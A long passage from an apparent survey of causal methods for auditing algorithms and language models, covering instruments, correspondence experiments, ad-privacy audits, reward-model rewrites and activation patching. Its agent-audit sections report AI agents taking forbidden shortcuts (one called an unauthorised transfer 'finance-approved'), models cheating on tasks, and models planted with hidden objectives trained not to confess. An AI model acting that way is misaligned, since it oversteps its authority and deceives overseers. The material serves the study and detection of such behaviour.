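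The method needs an exclusion restriction, meaning that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. A lenient judge who also had court dates texted to defendants would violate it. The method doesn't need monotonicity, so a judge who is lenient overall may be strict with some kinds of defendant. It instead needs the fitted curve to remain accurate beyond the release rates of the most lenient judges, some of whom release 85% of defendants or more.

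Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the same judges to trace the disparity to the algorithm's inputs. For a linear risk score, they show that the racial gap equals Σ_k Γ_k β_k, where β_k is the weight on input k and Γ_k is the difference in that input between Black and white defendants with equal misconduct potential. Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential, so any score that counts prior convictions against people rates Black defendants as riskier. They remove the gap by subtracting Γ_k from each Black defendant's value for input k before calculating the score.

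In a draft of the paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) reported that a conventional model's risk scores were 2.5 points, or 8%, higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with equal potential. Their corrected model removed this gap and had a mean squared error 12.1% lower, a result they call a "free lunch". The accuracy gain came from correcting for selective labels, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5%, so removing the racial gap reduced accuracy only slightly. But because the corrected model uses race explicitly, a developer who adopts it to avoid a disparate impact claim might face a disparate treatment claim.

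### When the data give only a range

Extrapolation produces a single estimate by assuming the shape of a curve. In the invented example, the judge who releases 90% of defendants sees misconduct by 28.8% of all her defendants. Nobody knows what the 10% she detained would have done, so the misconduct rate if she released everyone could be anywhere between 28.8% and 38.8%. An estimate of 35% implies that about 62% of the defendants the judge detained would have committed misconduct.

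Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when the choice of judge determines a single value. Their formula is a version of the Wald ratio among people with the same recorded features. It is correct only if the unrecorded traits that make a defendant's release depend on the judge are unrelated, on average, to the risk of misconduct. This will often be false. For example, judges may disagree most about defendants who seem to have a drug problem, and those defendants may also be more likely to miss a hearing. Chen and colleagues regard the condition as too strong for many uses, so they also derive the narrowest range that the data support without it.

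A range can answer a practical question. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider a regulator who asks whether an organisation could replace its algorithm with one more accurate for both groups and no less fair. They allow any pattern of missing outcomes and assume, in the existing algorithm's favour, that it was right about every person whose outcome is missing.

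Suppose a court has outcomes for 800 of 1,000 defendants in one group. The existing algorithm is wrong about 240 of the 800, and a rival is wrong about 180. The two disagree about 40 of the 200 defendants with missing outcomes. Even if the existing algorithm is right in all 40 cases, the rival's errors rise only to 220, so the rival is better whatever the missing outcomes are. If the algorithms disagreed about 80 of the 200, the rival's errors could rise to 260, and the data would not be enough to tell which is better. Liu and colleagues show how to construct an algorithm that improves accuracy for both groups under every possible set of missing outcomes, when one exists. Their result covers yes-or-no outcomes and defines fairness as a small difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. They have not yet published an application to real data.

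Language-model evaluations can also have missing information. Developers sometimes sample many answers to a question and take the most common one. If the log records only that 4 of 10 answers were correct, the result of the vote is unknown, because the correct answer would lose if the six wrong answers were identical but win if they were all different. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) calculates the range of results compatible with such logs, and an exact result when the log also records how often each answer occurred.

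### Instruments for language models

Studies that use an instrument to explain a language model's own behaviour are hard to find, likely in part because researchers often have a better option. In the fallback example, a company could run the hard prompts through the small model and count the unsafe answers, which would provide the information that the instrument can't.

Rerunning prompts does not show how users would have responded to the new answers. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, address this problem for services where users choose the model. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries highly, so the logged ratings of different models come from different kinds of reader. Their solution is to replay each model on stored prompts to see what it would have written, and to run a small experiment that assigns models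 at random to see how people rate such answers. Under their assumptions, these two steps are enough to identify each model's average rating. The large log of ordinary use only makes the estimate more precise and cannot replace the experiment, however large it is.

Their result applies to single exchanges. In a long conversation, the user's reaction to one answer shapes the next prompt, so replaying stored prompts no longer shows what would have happened. An instrument such as a rate-limit fallback would be more useful for studying long conversations. It would also be more useful to an outside auditor who has the logs but no permission to run the models or randomise users.

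Instruments are more common in research on people who work with AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen customer-service agents access to an AI assistant. Of the agents with access, 17.9% never used it, and those with less experience and lower customer ratings used it more. Comparing users with non-users would therefore make the assistant look worse than it is. Random access can serve as an instrument for use, provided that access has no effect on agents who don't use the assistant. In health care, a government randomly assigned facilities to a system that recommends how to distribute medicines, and *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) used the assignment as an instrument for whether facilities followed the recommendations.

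Gradual rollouts may also give auditors a natural experiment. In September 2026 the French company Mistral began moving users of its chatbot to a new version in phases. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had been putting the same questions to the chatbot for two weeks when the account it used was switched to the new version. The chatbot's average score for the presidential actions then fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its comments became almost three times as long. An auditor with many accounts could compare the switched accounts with those still on the old version on the same day. If Mistral chose the order without regard to how people used the chatbot, this comparison would give the effect of the new version as a whole. It would not isolate the effect of a new model, because the interface and the reasoning option changed at the same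 time.

Auditors could ask a language model to suggest instruments. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) does this with a group of AI agents that propose and criticise candidates, and it scores the suggestions by whether they lead to consistent estimates of the same effect. Agreement is weak evidence of validity, however, because instruments with the same flaw will also agree. Researchers might also use steering within the model as an instrument for evaluation awareness, but *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering towards sycophancy raised awareness about as much as steering towards scheming, so steering may well affect behaviour by routes other than awareness.

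Training also produces natural experiments. Before training, developers choose a vocabulary of word fragments, usually with an algorithm that adds fragments one at a time until it reaches a preset number. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) uses regression discontinuity to compare fragments that just made the list with those that just missed it. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so a jump in the model's behaviour at the cut-off is an effect of inclusion. Like the fallback estimate, this one is local and may not hold for very common fragments far from the cut-off.

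The order of a model's training data can serve a similar purpose. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much a model improves on a passage after training on it with how much it improves over the same period on passages not yet used in training. In the Pythia models, a set of open models for research, memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and its strength depended on the data order and the learning rate. Pythia's developers published the order of the training data and many intermediate versions of each model, but outside auditors of commercial models rarely get either.

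## The case for changing the input and comparing

An auditor who runs an experiment can vary the treatment directly, whereas one who relies on an instrument has to wait for something else to vary it. If two inputs differ in only one respect, and the outputs differ systematically over many such pairs, the difference in the inputs caused the difference in the outputs. No hidden confounder can explain the result, because the auditor decided which input got which condition. The auditor needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs, and can work without the model's weights, its training data or the developer's help.

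The design comes from audit studies of discrimination, which social scientists have run since the 1950s, according to *Auditing of AI* (2024). Surveys are a poor substitute because people tend to give socially acceptable answers (Sariola, 2025, *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems*). In a correspondence experiment, an audit study that uses written applications, researchers answer real advertisements with invented résumés and assign the names at random. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004, *Are Emily and Greg more employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*) sent about 5,000 such résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among white Americans got about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

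An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would probably notice, so researchers also have to vary the wording and layout and average over the variations. With a hiring tool that scores each application separately, they can submit copies that differ only in the name.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose an auditor takes 200 applications and submits each twice, once under the name James and once under the name Emma. Each time, the tool either recommends an interview or doesn't.

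| | Emma recommended | Emma rejected |
|---|---|---|
| James recommended | 70 | 30 |
| James rejected | 12 | 88 |

The tool recommends James 100 times (50%) and Emma 82 times (41%), so the net effect of the name is 9 percentage points. This difference comes entirely from the 42 pairs that disagree. The tool recommends only James in 30 of them and only Emma in 12, and (30 − 12)/200 is 9 percentage points.

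The sign test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. If the name had no effect, each of the 42 pairs would be as likely to favour Emma as James. A fair coin tossed 42 times gives a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12, in either direction, about 0.8% of the time. The auditor therefore has good evidence that the name matters, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 3 to 15 points. If the auditor had used 400 different applications, 200 under each name, the same two rates would have given an interval from about −1 to 19 points, because differences between the applicants would have added noise.

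The auditor should report the size of the effect along with the test. If the same 42 pairs had disagreed out of 2,000, the sign test would have given the same result, but the net effect would have been only 0.9 points.

The 12 pairs that favoured Emma may reflect chance rather than an occasional preference for women, because a language model's answers can vary from run to run even when the name stays the same. The auditor can measure this variation by submitting each application twice as James. If about 24 of those 200 pairs disagree, chance could account for all 12 pairs that favoured Emma and 12 of the 30 that favoured James, leaving 18 to attribute to the name.

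### Information flow as a causal effect

Computer scientists reached the same design from research on security. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, wanted to know how an outsider could find out what a website does with data about its visitors. Security researchers already had a definition for programs they could inspect. A program has some inputs that should stay secret and some that are public, and information flows from the secret inputs to the public outputs if changing a secret can change what the public sees. Write Q(s, p) for the probability distribution of the public outputs when the secret inputs are s and the public inputs are p. A program is free of such flows, a property called noninterference, if

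Q(s₁, p) = Q(s₂, p) for all s₁, s₂ and p

Pearl's definition of a causal effect has the same form. With Z held at z, X has an effect on Y if there are two values x₁ and x₂ for which

P(Y | do(X = x₁), do(Z = z)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x₂), do(Z = z))

A program violates noninterference, meaning that information flows from its secret inputs to its public outputs, if and only if the secret inputs have a causal effect on those outputs for some fixed setting of the public inputs. Tschantz and colleagues prove this by translating the program into a causal model with a variable for each input and output at each moment. Auditors can therefore use the methods of experimental science to detect the use of data.

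They also prove that no black-box method can detect a flow with certainty, because a program that ignores its inputs could have produced the same outputs. Nor can a black-box method prove that there is no flow, because the program might respond to an input that nobody tried. Random assignment makes false detections unlikely, since the outputs of a program that ignored its inputs would rarely happen to match the assignment. It does much less to prevent missed flows, which matter more when an auditor wants to say that a system is safe.

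Tschantz and colleagues recommend a permutation test to calculate how unlikely a result is. Suppose an auditor opens ten fresh browsers, picks five at random to visit websites about cars, and counts the car advertisements each browser receives. If the visits had no effect, each browser would have received the same advertisements whichever group it was in, so the auditor can relabel the browsers and recalculate the difference between the groups for each of the 252 ways to choose five browsers out of ten.

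p = (relabellings with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (all relabellings)

If the five browsers that visited car sites got the five highest counts, with no ties between the groups, only one of the 252 possible relabellings gives a difference that large, so the p-value is about 0.4%.

Most standard tests assume that treating one unit doesn't affect the others, and advertising breaks this assumption. Tschantz and colleagues found that a browser running alone received a wider variety of advertisements than one running alongside seven others. In one experiment, the browser running alone received 37 different advertisements and the other received 25, and three repeats gave the same pattern. The permutation test can still establish that an effect exists in these conditions, but not how large it would be if every user got the treatment.

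Random assignment also protects against changes over time. Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names common among Black people brought up more ads suggesting an arrest record than searches for names common among white people. She collected the results over a month and did not report the order of the searches. Tschantz and colleagues had no reason to think that timing explained her result, but only a random order could have ruled that out.

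### What the browsers received

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, built a tool that uses this method. In one experiment, they ran 1,000 automated browsers and set the gender on Google's advertising settings page to female for half and male for the rest. All the browsers visited 100 employment websites and then collected advertisements from the *Times of India*.

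Anyone who compares hundreds of advertisements will find some that went mostly to one group by chance. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on the advertisements that 900 of the browsers had received, and it correctly guessed the gender setting of 93% of the other 100. A permutation test that shuffled browsers only within batches running at the same time put the probability of such a result by chance below 0.005%. The clearest difference was in advertisements for a coaching service that promised executive jobs paying over $200,000. The male group received them 1,852 times and the female group 318 times.

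When the researchers repeated the experiment two months later, these advertisements appeared only 48 times. All 48 went to the male group, but the overall difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Audit results can go out of date, and *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) addresses this problem for fairness audits of language models.

Datta and colleagues couldn't determine who was responsible. The advertiser might have asked for men, or Google's software might have steered the advertisements towards them. The experiment established the combined effect of Google and its advertisers, and a regulator would need records from both to divide the blame. It also tested the effect of a box on a settings page, which the researchers call a surrogate for gender, and a real woman's browsing history might have produced a different result.

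Another of their experiments measured both the advertisements that browsers received and the contents of Google's settings page, which was supposed to show users what Google had inferred about them. Browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse received 3,309 advertisements for a rehabilitation centre, 16% of all the advertisements they saw, while the control group received none. The settings page stayed empty for both groups. The visits affected the advertisements but not the page, so the page did not show everything that Google's system was using. One possible reason is that the browsers had visited the centre's own website, and advertisers often pay to reach people who have been to their site before.

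### Language models as recruiters

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) ran a correspondence experiment on eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and kept the 801 applicants who had submitted both a résumé and a video interview. Each model read the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and rated the applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

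They first used GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applications to calculate the kind of ratio that New York's law requires. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants if only a rating of 5 counted as selection, worse if a 4 was enough, and about the same if a 3 was enough. The estimates at the higher cut-offs were imprecise, and any gap could have come from differences in qualifications.

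The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, for a total of 6,408 applications per model. They changed the names, titles and pronouns, and replaced each applicant's college with one drawn at random from three similar Texas universities. To check the changes, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time, and the failures came mainly from weaker models that gave no usable answer.

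The models generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white applicants, with smaller racial differences in Mistral's models. Gaebler and colleagues call the differences moderate, and the scale on their chart is marked from −0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told the model to follow official anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. They did not repeat these checks on the other seven models.

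Other tasks have given the opposite result. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes how Donald Bowen and colleagues changed the race and credit score on real loan applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. In the published version of the hiring audit, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues suggest that later stages of training, in which developers try to correct a model's biases, may have caused the preference they found. They did not test this explanation, which would require more than changing the applications.

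The researchers also gave the model the original applications without names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender. The selection ratios changed little, so those signs probably explain little of the gaps in the original ratings. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the blinded applications. The experiment on names therefore measures only one way race could influence a rating.

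### Old experiments as test data

Audit studies of people can also help developers who train hiring models on past decisions. These developers often try to correct for bias in those decisions, but they cannot easily tell whether a correction has worked unless they know how much of the gap between groups was due to bias. Researchers running an audit study know this because they made the applicants equal.

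Sariola describes using a field experiment on age discrimination in this way. Older applicants received callbacks at a rate 4.66% lower than younger ones, and because the applications were otherwise comparable, the researchers could estimate what each applicant would have received in the other age group. They then tested popular methods for making models fair, including one that equalises base rates, so that each group has the same share of successful applicants in the training data. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models trained this way looked unbiased on the usual measures, but a gap of 10% remained after the researchers corrected the biased labels in the test data. In some conditions the measured discrimination changed direction.

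The researchers also altered the data so that one group really was better qualified. The fairness methods then introduced discrimination, because they are designed to remove any gap between groups. Few developers have suitable audit data for their own field, however. Sariola is looking for ways to approximate it from court records in which judges revised the bond they had set.

### Matched versions of an agent's task

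For an AI agent, the auditor can change the situation instead of a name. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models for behaviour that could help an agent with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources or resisting shutdown. Each of its seven workplace tasks had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to exceed its budget, and the agent can request an extension or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

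The researchers wrote eight versions of every task and ran each version three times per model, for 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%). The table gives the published counts for the baseline and the blocked version. The other counts are calculated from the published differences and the total.

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
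| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | |
| Agent under observation | 6 | +1.0 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 | +4.8 |
| Critical stakes | 4 | 0.0 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 | −0.5 (from critical stakes) |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 | +6.2 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | −7.6 (from permitted) |
| Official route blocked | 37 | +15.7 |

Raising the stakes had no measurable effect, but blocking the official route had a large one. The best evidence about motive comes from the two versions that permitted the shortcut. Permission was the same in both, so the drop from 17 to 1 suggests that agents took the shortcut because it helped with the task. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had no such comparison and had to rely largely on the reasons that agents wrote down.

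The average does not show how much the models differed. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in any version. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of blocking is also specific to these tasks, because an agent can take a shortcut only if it can find and use one.

They then tried some remedies on the Gemini models in the three tasks with the most shortcuts. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the task was stuck. The samples are small, but an operator could act on this result without knowing how the models work internally.

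### Did only the name change?

All these experiments assume that the auditor changed only the feature of interest, but changing a name rarely changes only race. A name can also suggest age, because names go in and out of fashion, and social class, because richer and poorer parents often choose different names. A tool that scores Jamal below Greg may be responding to race or to what the name suggests about the applicant's background. Using more names doesn't help if race and class are correlated across the list. The auditor can choose names that match in age and class, or state the applicant's age and background in every application so that the name adds less information about either.

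Gaebler and colleagues chose their names from North Carolina's voter records. They trained a model to predict race and gender from a name and kept the twenty highest-ranked names for each group. These names signal race and gender strongly, but many applicants have less distinctive names, and the effect on them may be smaller. The check of what the audited models inferred from the names covered only race and gender, so it can't show whether the names also suggested different ages or classes.

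Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that even perfectly chosen names would not solve the problem. A causal diagram with arrows from sex to a person's other features treats sex as a trait that exists apart from its social consequences. In their view, many of those supposed consequences are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. This would mean that an auditor can't change a person's sex while holding all their other features fixed, because some of those features are part of the category.

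In the Texas audit, for example, Gaebler and colleagues replaced the applicants' colleges because a historically Black college or a women's college would have revealed race or gender. They also removed references to spouses and children. A tool that marked down graduates of historically Black colleges could therefore pass their test. If attending such a college is part of what race means in American life, the experiment left out some of the discrimination it was meant to detect.

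Defenders of the method can reply that the treatment is a piece of text. If replacing one name with another changes the score, the tool responds to the name, regardless of what race is. A response to a name that signals race is relevant evidence of disparate treatment, even if the applicant is fictional. This reply works well when an audit finds a difference but is weaker when it finds none, because the tool may still penalise other differences between the groups, as Vecchione and colleagues argued. To choose which of these to change along with the name, an auditor must decide which count as qualifications, and no experiment can settle that. The auditor can at least publish a full list of what changed and what stayed the same, and run the test both with and without the disputed features.

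A related objection is that auditors invent the variables whose effects they measure. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (Bynum and Cho, 2024) proposes a method that makes this easy to see. The user writes each variable as a set of possible sentences and draws a causal diagram. The language model then chooses a sentence for each variable after reading only the sentences for that variable's direct causes. In a toy example, GPT-2 produced data that fitted a diagram in which the weather influences where people exercise and their marathon times, and also data that fitted a diagram in which where people exercise and their marathon times influence the weather.

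Bynum and Cho suggest using the method to audit models for discrimination. Any effect an auditor found would depend on the diagram and the sentences as well as on the model, so two auditors could reach different answers about the same model. Every experiment with text has this problem to some extent because, as *Compared to What?* pointed out, a variable has to enter the prompt in some particular wording. Medical trials have it too, since a trial of "more exercise" has to settle on a particular kind and amount. A sensible auditor would test several wordings and diagrams and limit the conclusion to effects that appear in most of them.

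### Rewriting twice

An auditor can easily swap names, but has to rewrite whole passages to test the effect of tone or helpfulness. Language models can do this cheaply, but they tend to change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score a language model's responses and so influence what it learns in training. They wanted to measure how much a reward model's score depends on a single attribute, such as positive sentiment.

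Comparing existing positive and negative responses would be misleading if the negative ones also had more typing errors. Asking a language model to make each negative response positive creates a different problem, because GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors as it rewrote. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compare the two rewrites.

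Suppose positive sentiment really adds 1.0 to the reward and correcting the typing errors adds 0.5.

| Response | Sentiment | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | negative | yes | 3.0 |
| First rewrite | positive | no | 4.5 |
| Second rewrite | negative | no | 3.5 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 1.5, which includes the effect of the corrections. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 1.0. If the original had been positive, with a reward of 4.0, the first rewrite would have scored 3.5, and comparing it with the original would have given an effect of only 0.5. The single-rewrite errors in this example would cancel in a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative originals, but not in other datasets.

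Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average under two main assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the reward whatever the sentiment. If the rewriter made negative responses shorter than positive ones, for example, the second rewrite would not cancel the difference in length, and the estimate would include its effect.

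An auditor can look for unintended changes by comparing the rewards of the originals with those of the second rewrites. If only sentiment changed, the two distributions should match. Reber and colleagues found a clear shift for one reward model, which shows that the rewriter changed something else. The comparison can't show whether the changes were the same in both directions. To check that, the auditor has to measure features such as length and formality in the two sets of rewrites, and this covers only the features they think of.

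### When the scores are wrong

The outcome can go wrong as well as the input. Suppose 10% of a model's replies to one set of prompts are harmful, compared with 20% of its replies to another. An automatic scorer misses a fifth of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 12.5% of the first set and 20% of the second, a difference of 7.5 points instead of 10. If m is the share of harmful replies that the scorer misses and f is the share of harmless replies that it flags, and both are the same for the two sets, then

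measured difference = (1 − m − f) × true difference

Adding the same number of points to both rates would not change the difference between them. Equal error rates like these shrink the difference but don't reverse it, provided that m and f add up to less than 1. Unequal error rates can create a difference where none exists. If 10% of the replies in each set are harmful, but the scorer misses half of the harmful ones in the second set because they are so polite, it will flag 12.5% of the first set and 9.5% of the second, and the auditor will wrongly report a three-point improvement.

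Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reduced this risk by scoring the state of the files and accounts at the end of each run instead of the agent's own report. One agent described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved", and a scorer that relied on its report might have missed the violation. The automatic scorer found 84 shortcuts. After reading the transcripts, the researchers added two more, both in the version with the official route blocked, which raised the estimated effect of blocking from 14.8 to 15.7 points. A further review supported 83 of the 86 cases. Even if the three doubtful ones were all in the blocked version, agents would still have taken 34 shortcuts there, compared with 4 in the baseline.

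A tool that doesn't work can look fair. *Fairness Is Not Enough* points out that fairness tests often assume the tool works. A tool that gave random scores would treat James and Emma alike on average, and so would a tool that gave everybody a 4. Before reporting that a name had no effect, an auditor should make a change that ought to lower the score, such as removing ten years of relevant experience, and check that the score falls.

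Sometimes the dispute is over what should count as success. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting cheating as failure gave the lower figure. METR does not consider either figure robust. The scoring rule would determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above or below a model that had a 20-hour horizon and never cheated. An employer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should count cheating as failure. An auditor who wants to know whether a new instruction makes the model cheat less should record cheating as a separate outcome, because a single success score could stay the same while the model switched between passing honestly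 and passing by cheating.

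## The case for changing the model's internal state

An experiment on inputs misses any behaviour that none of the inputs triggers, such as slanted policy advice about one country. The cause of the slant is still somewhere in the model. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer before. The model's weights, which are set during training, determine the calculation. An auditor who can read and change the activations might find the slant without happening to write a prompt that triggers it.

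Knowing the mechanism should also help to predict new cases. Observing a thousand refusals gives an auditor little basis for predicting how the model will respond to the next request. If they know that the model refuses whenever an internal detector for dangerous chemistry becomes active, they can work out which other requests will activate it. Joshi and colleagues compare extra access to having a magnet, which can identify the magnetised one of two iron filings when looking at them or weighing them can't.

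*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail for white-box access, which lets auditors read the weights and activations, retrain the model, and calculate gradients. Gradients show how a small change to each number in the input or model would affect the output, which makes it much easier to search for inputs that cause failures. People found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such a search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. Retraining can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed, since training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training. White-box auditors can also test the model separately from any filters around it. With queries alone, they can't tell whether the model refused a request or a filter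 blocked it.

Casper and colleagues also give an example about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who worries that a model panders to conservatives or liberals could train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is good evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, although a better classifier might succeed. But a capable chatbot probably keeps track of what users say about themselves, and if the classifier succeeds, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model uses that information to pander.

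Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and ask when auditors need more. The same query-based test works on any model, however it is built, while tests on internal states usually have to be adapted to each model. Developers also worry that deeper access could leak their weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work at the developer's offices.

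### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can test whether internal access helps by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier exercises with human teams. In one, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In the other, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models.

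Human teams can't repeat a search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

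| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools were black-box, and each used a second AI model to write varied prompts. Without the second model, the same tools did no better than chat alone. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but continuing raw text reached 86.6% on those models. On models with the stricter training against confession, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points.

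One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. No white-box tool helped to find it. But when the models had to write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how it was planted.

These results are evidence against the idea that internal access always makes hidden behaviour easier to find. But all 14 behaviours appeared in the models' outputs when researchers wrote suitable scenarios, so the study did not cover behaviours that no available test elicits, where white-box access should matter most. A stronger agent might also have made better use of the white-box tools. The best black-box tools require control over the raw text that the model receives, which an ordinary chat window does not provide, so an outside auditor negotiating for access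 might do well to ask for that control first.

Most of the white-box tools in the study only read the activations. They can suggest what to look for, but an auditor has to change an activation to learn what it causes.

### Patching a component

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with prompts about landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activations substituted for that component's own. If the model then outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component is important for recalling where landmarks are.

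The researcher repeats this over many pairs of inputs, A and B. The estimand is

average of [output on B with the component's state from A − output on B]

This is an experiment like the one with James and Emma, except that the treatment is a component's state instead of a name. It identifies the average effect of changing that component, for those pairs and that measure of the output. It does not show that the component is necessary or the only route to the answer.

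A hypothetical network with two components shows why. Each component is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and the network refuses if the larger value is above 0.5.

| Run | Component 1 | Component 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 1 | refuses |
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | answers |
| Harmless request, component 1 from the harmful run | 1 | 0 | refuses |
| Harmful request, component 1 from the harmless run | 0 | 1 | refuses |
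| Harmful request, both from the harmless run | 0 | 0 | answers |

The third run shows that changing component 1 is enough to cause a refusal, but the fourth shows that the network refuses harmful requests without it. An auditor who saw only the third run might wrongly report that component 1 is the network's refusal mechanism. If the network refused only when both values were above 0.5, patching component 1 into the harmless run would do nothing, but patching it into the harmful run would prevent the refusal. An auditor therefore needs to patch in both directions.

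### Removing a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activations to a fixed value, such as zero or their average over many inputs. With component 1 set to zero on the harmful request, the network still refuses, as it did in the fourth run.

In real language models, other components can make up for one that a researcher removes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each sufficient for the same behaviour. A component may therefore contribute to a behaviour even if removing it changes nothing. Removing components in groups can reveal these backups, but a network with only 20 components has more than a million possible groups.

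When an ablation changes the model's behaviour, it identifies the effect, on the tested prompts, of replacing the component's state with the chosen value. Many components are never at zero in normal use, so setting one to zero may have a different effect from setting it to another value. Joshi and colleagues add that an ablation may suppress a behaviour on the test prompts but fail to suppress it on a different kind of prompt.

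### Steering

Patching and ablation replace an activation, whereas steering adds something to it. The researcher collects pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, and averages the difference between the activations they produce. The result is a list of numbers v, called a steering vector. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations h at some layer:

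h′ = h + αv

Sheshadri and colleagues did this at layer 40, at every position in the text. Other researchers have used steering to make a model less aware that it is being tested.

Steering identifies the effect of adding a particular vector, at a particular strength, on the tested prompts. The name researchers give the vector is an interpretation. For example, models that Sheshadri and colleagues steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the auditing agent after false leads.

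Joshi and colleagues point out that steering along a direction may also fail to change the model's behaviour reliably, even when a classifier can use that direction to detect a feature accurately.

### A direction that the model does not use

Researchers often think that a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations instead of to a whole component. They can patch along one direction v, a vector of length 1, and leave everything else in the state unchanged. If the state is a on input A and b on input B, the patched state is

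b + (v·a − v·b)v

This can produce what Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion. Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the rest of the network ignores x and outputs y. Input A gives the state (2, 0) and input B gives (0, 0), so the output is 0 for both. Patching the whole state from A into B gives (2, 0), and the output correctly stays at 0.

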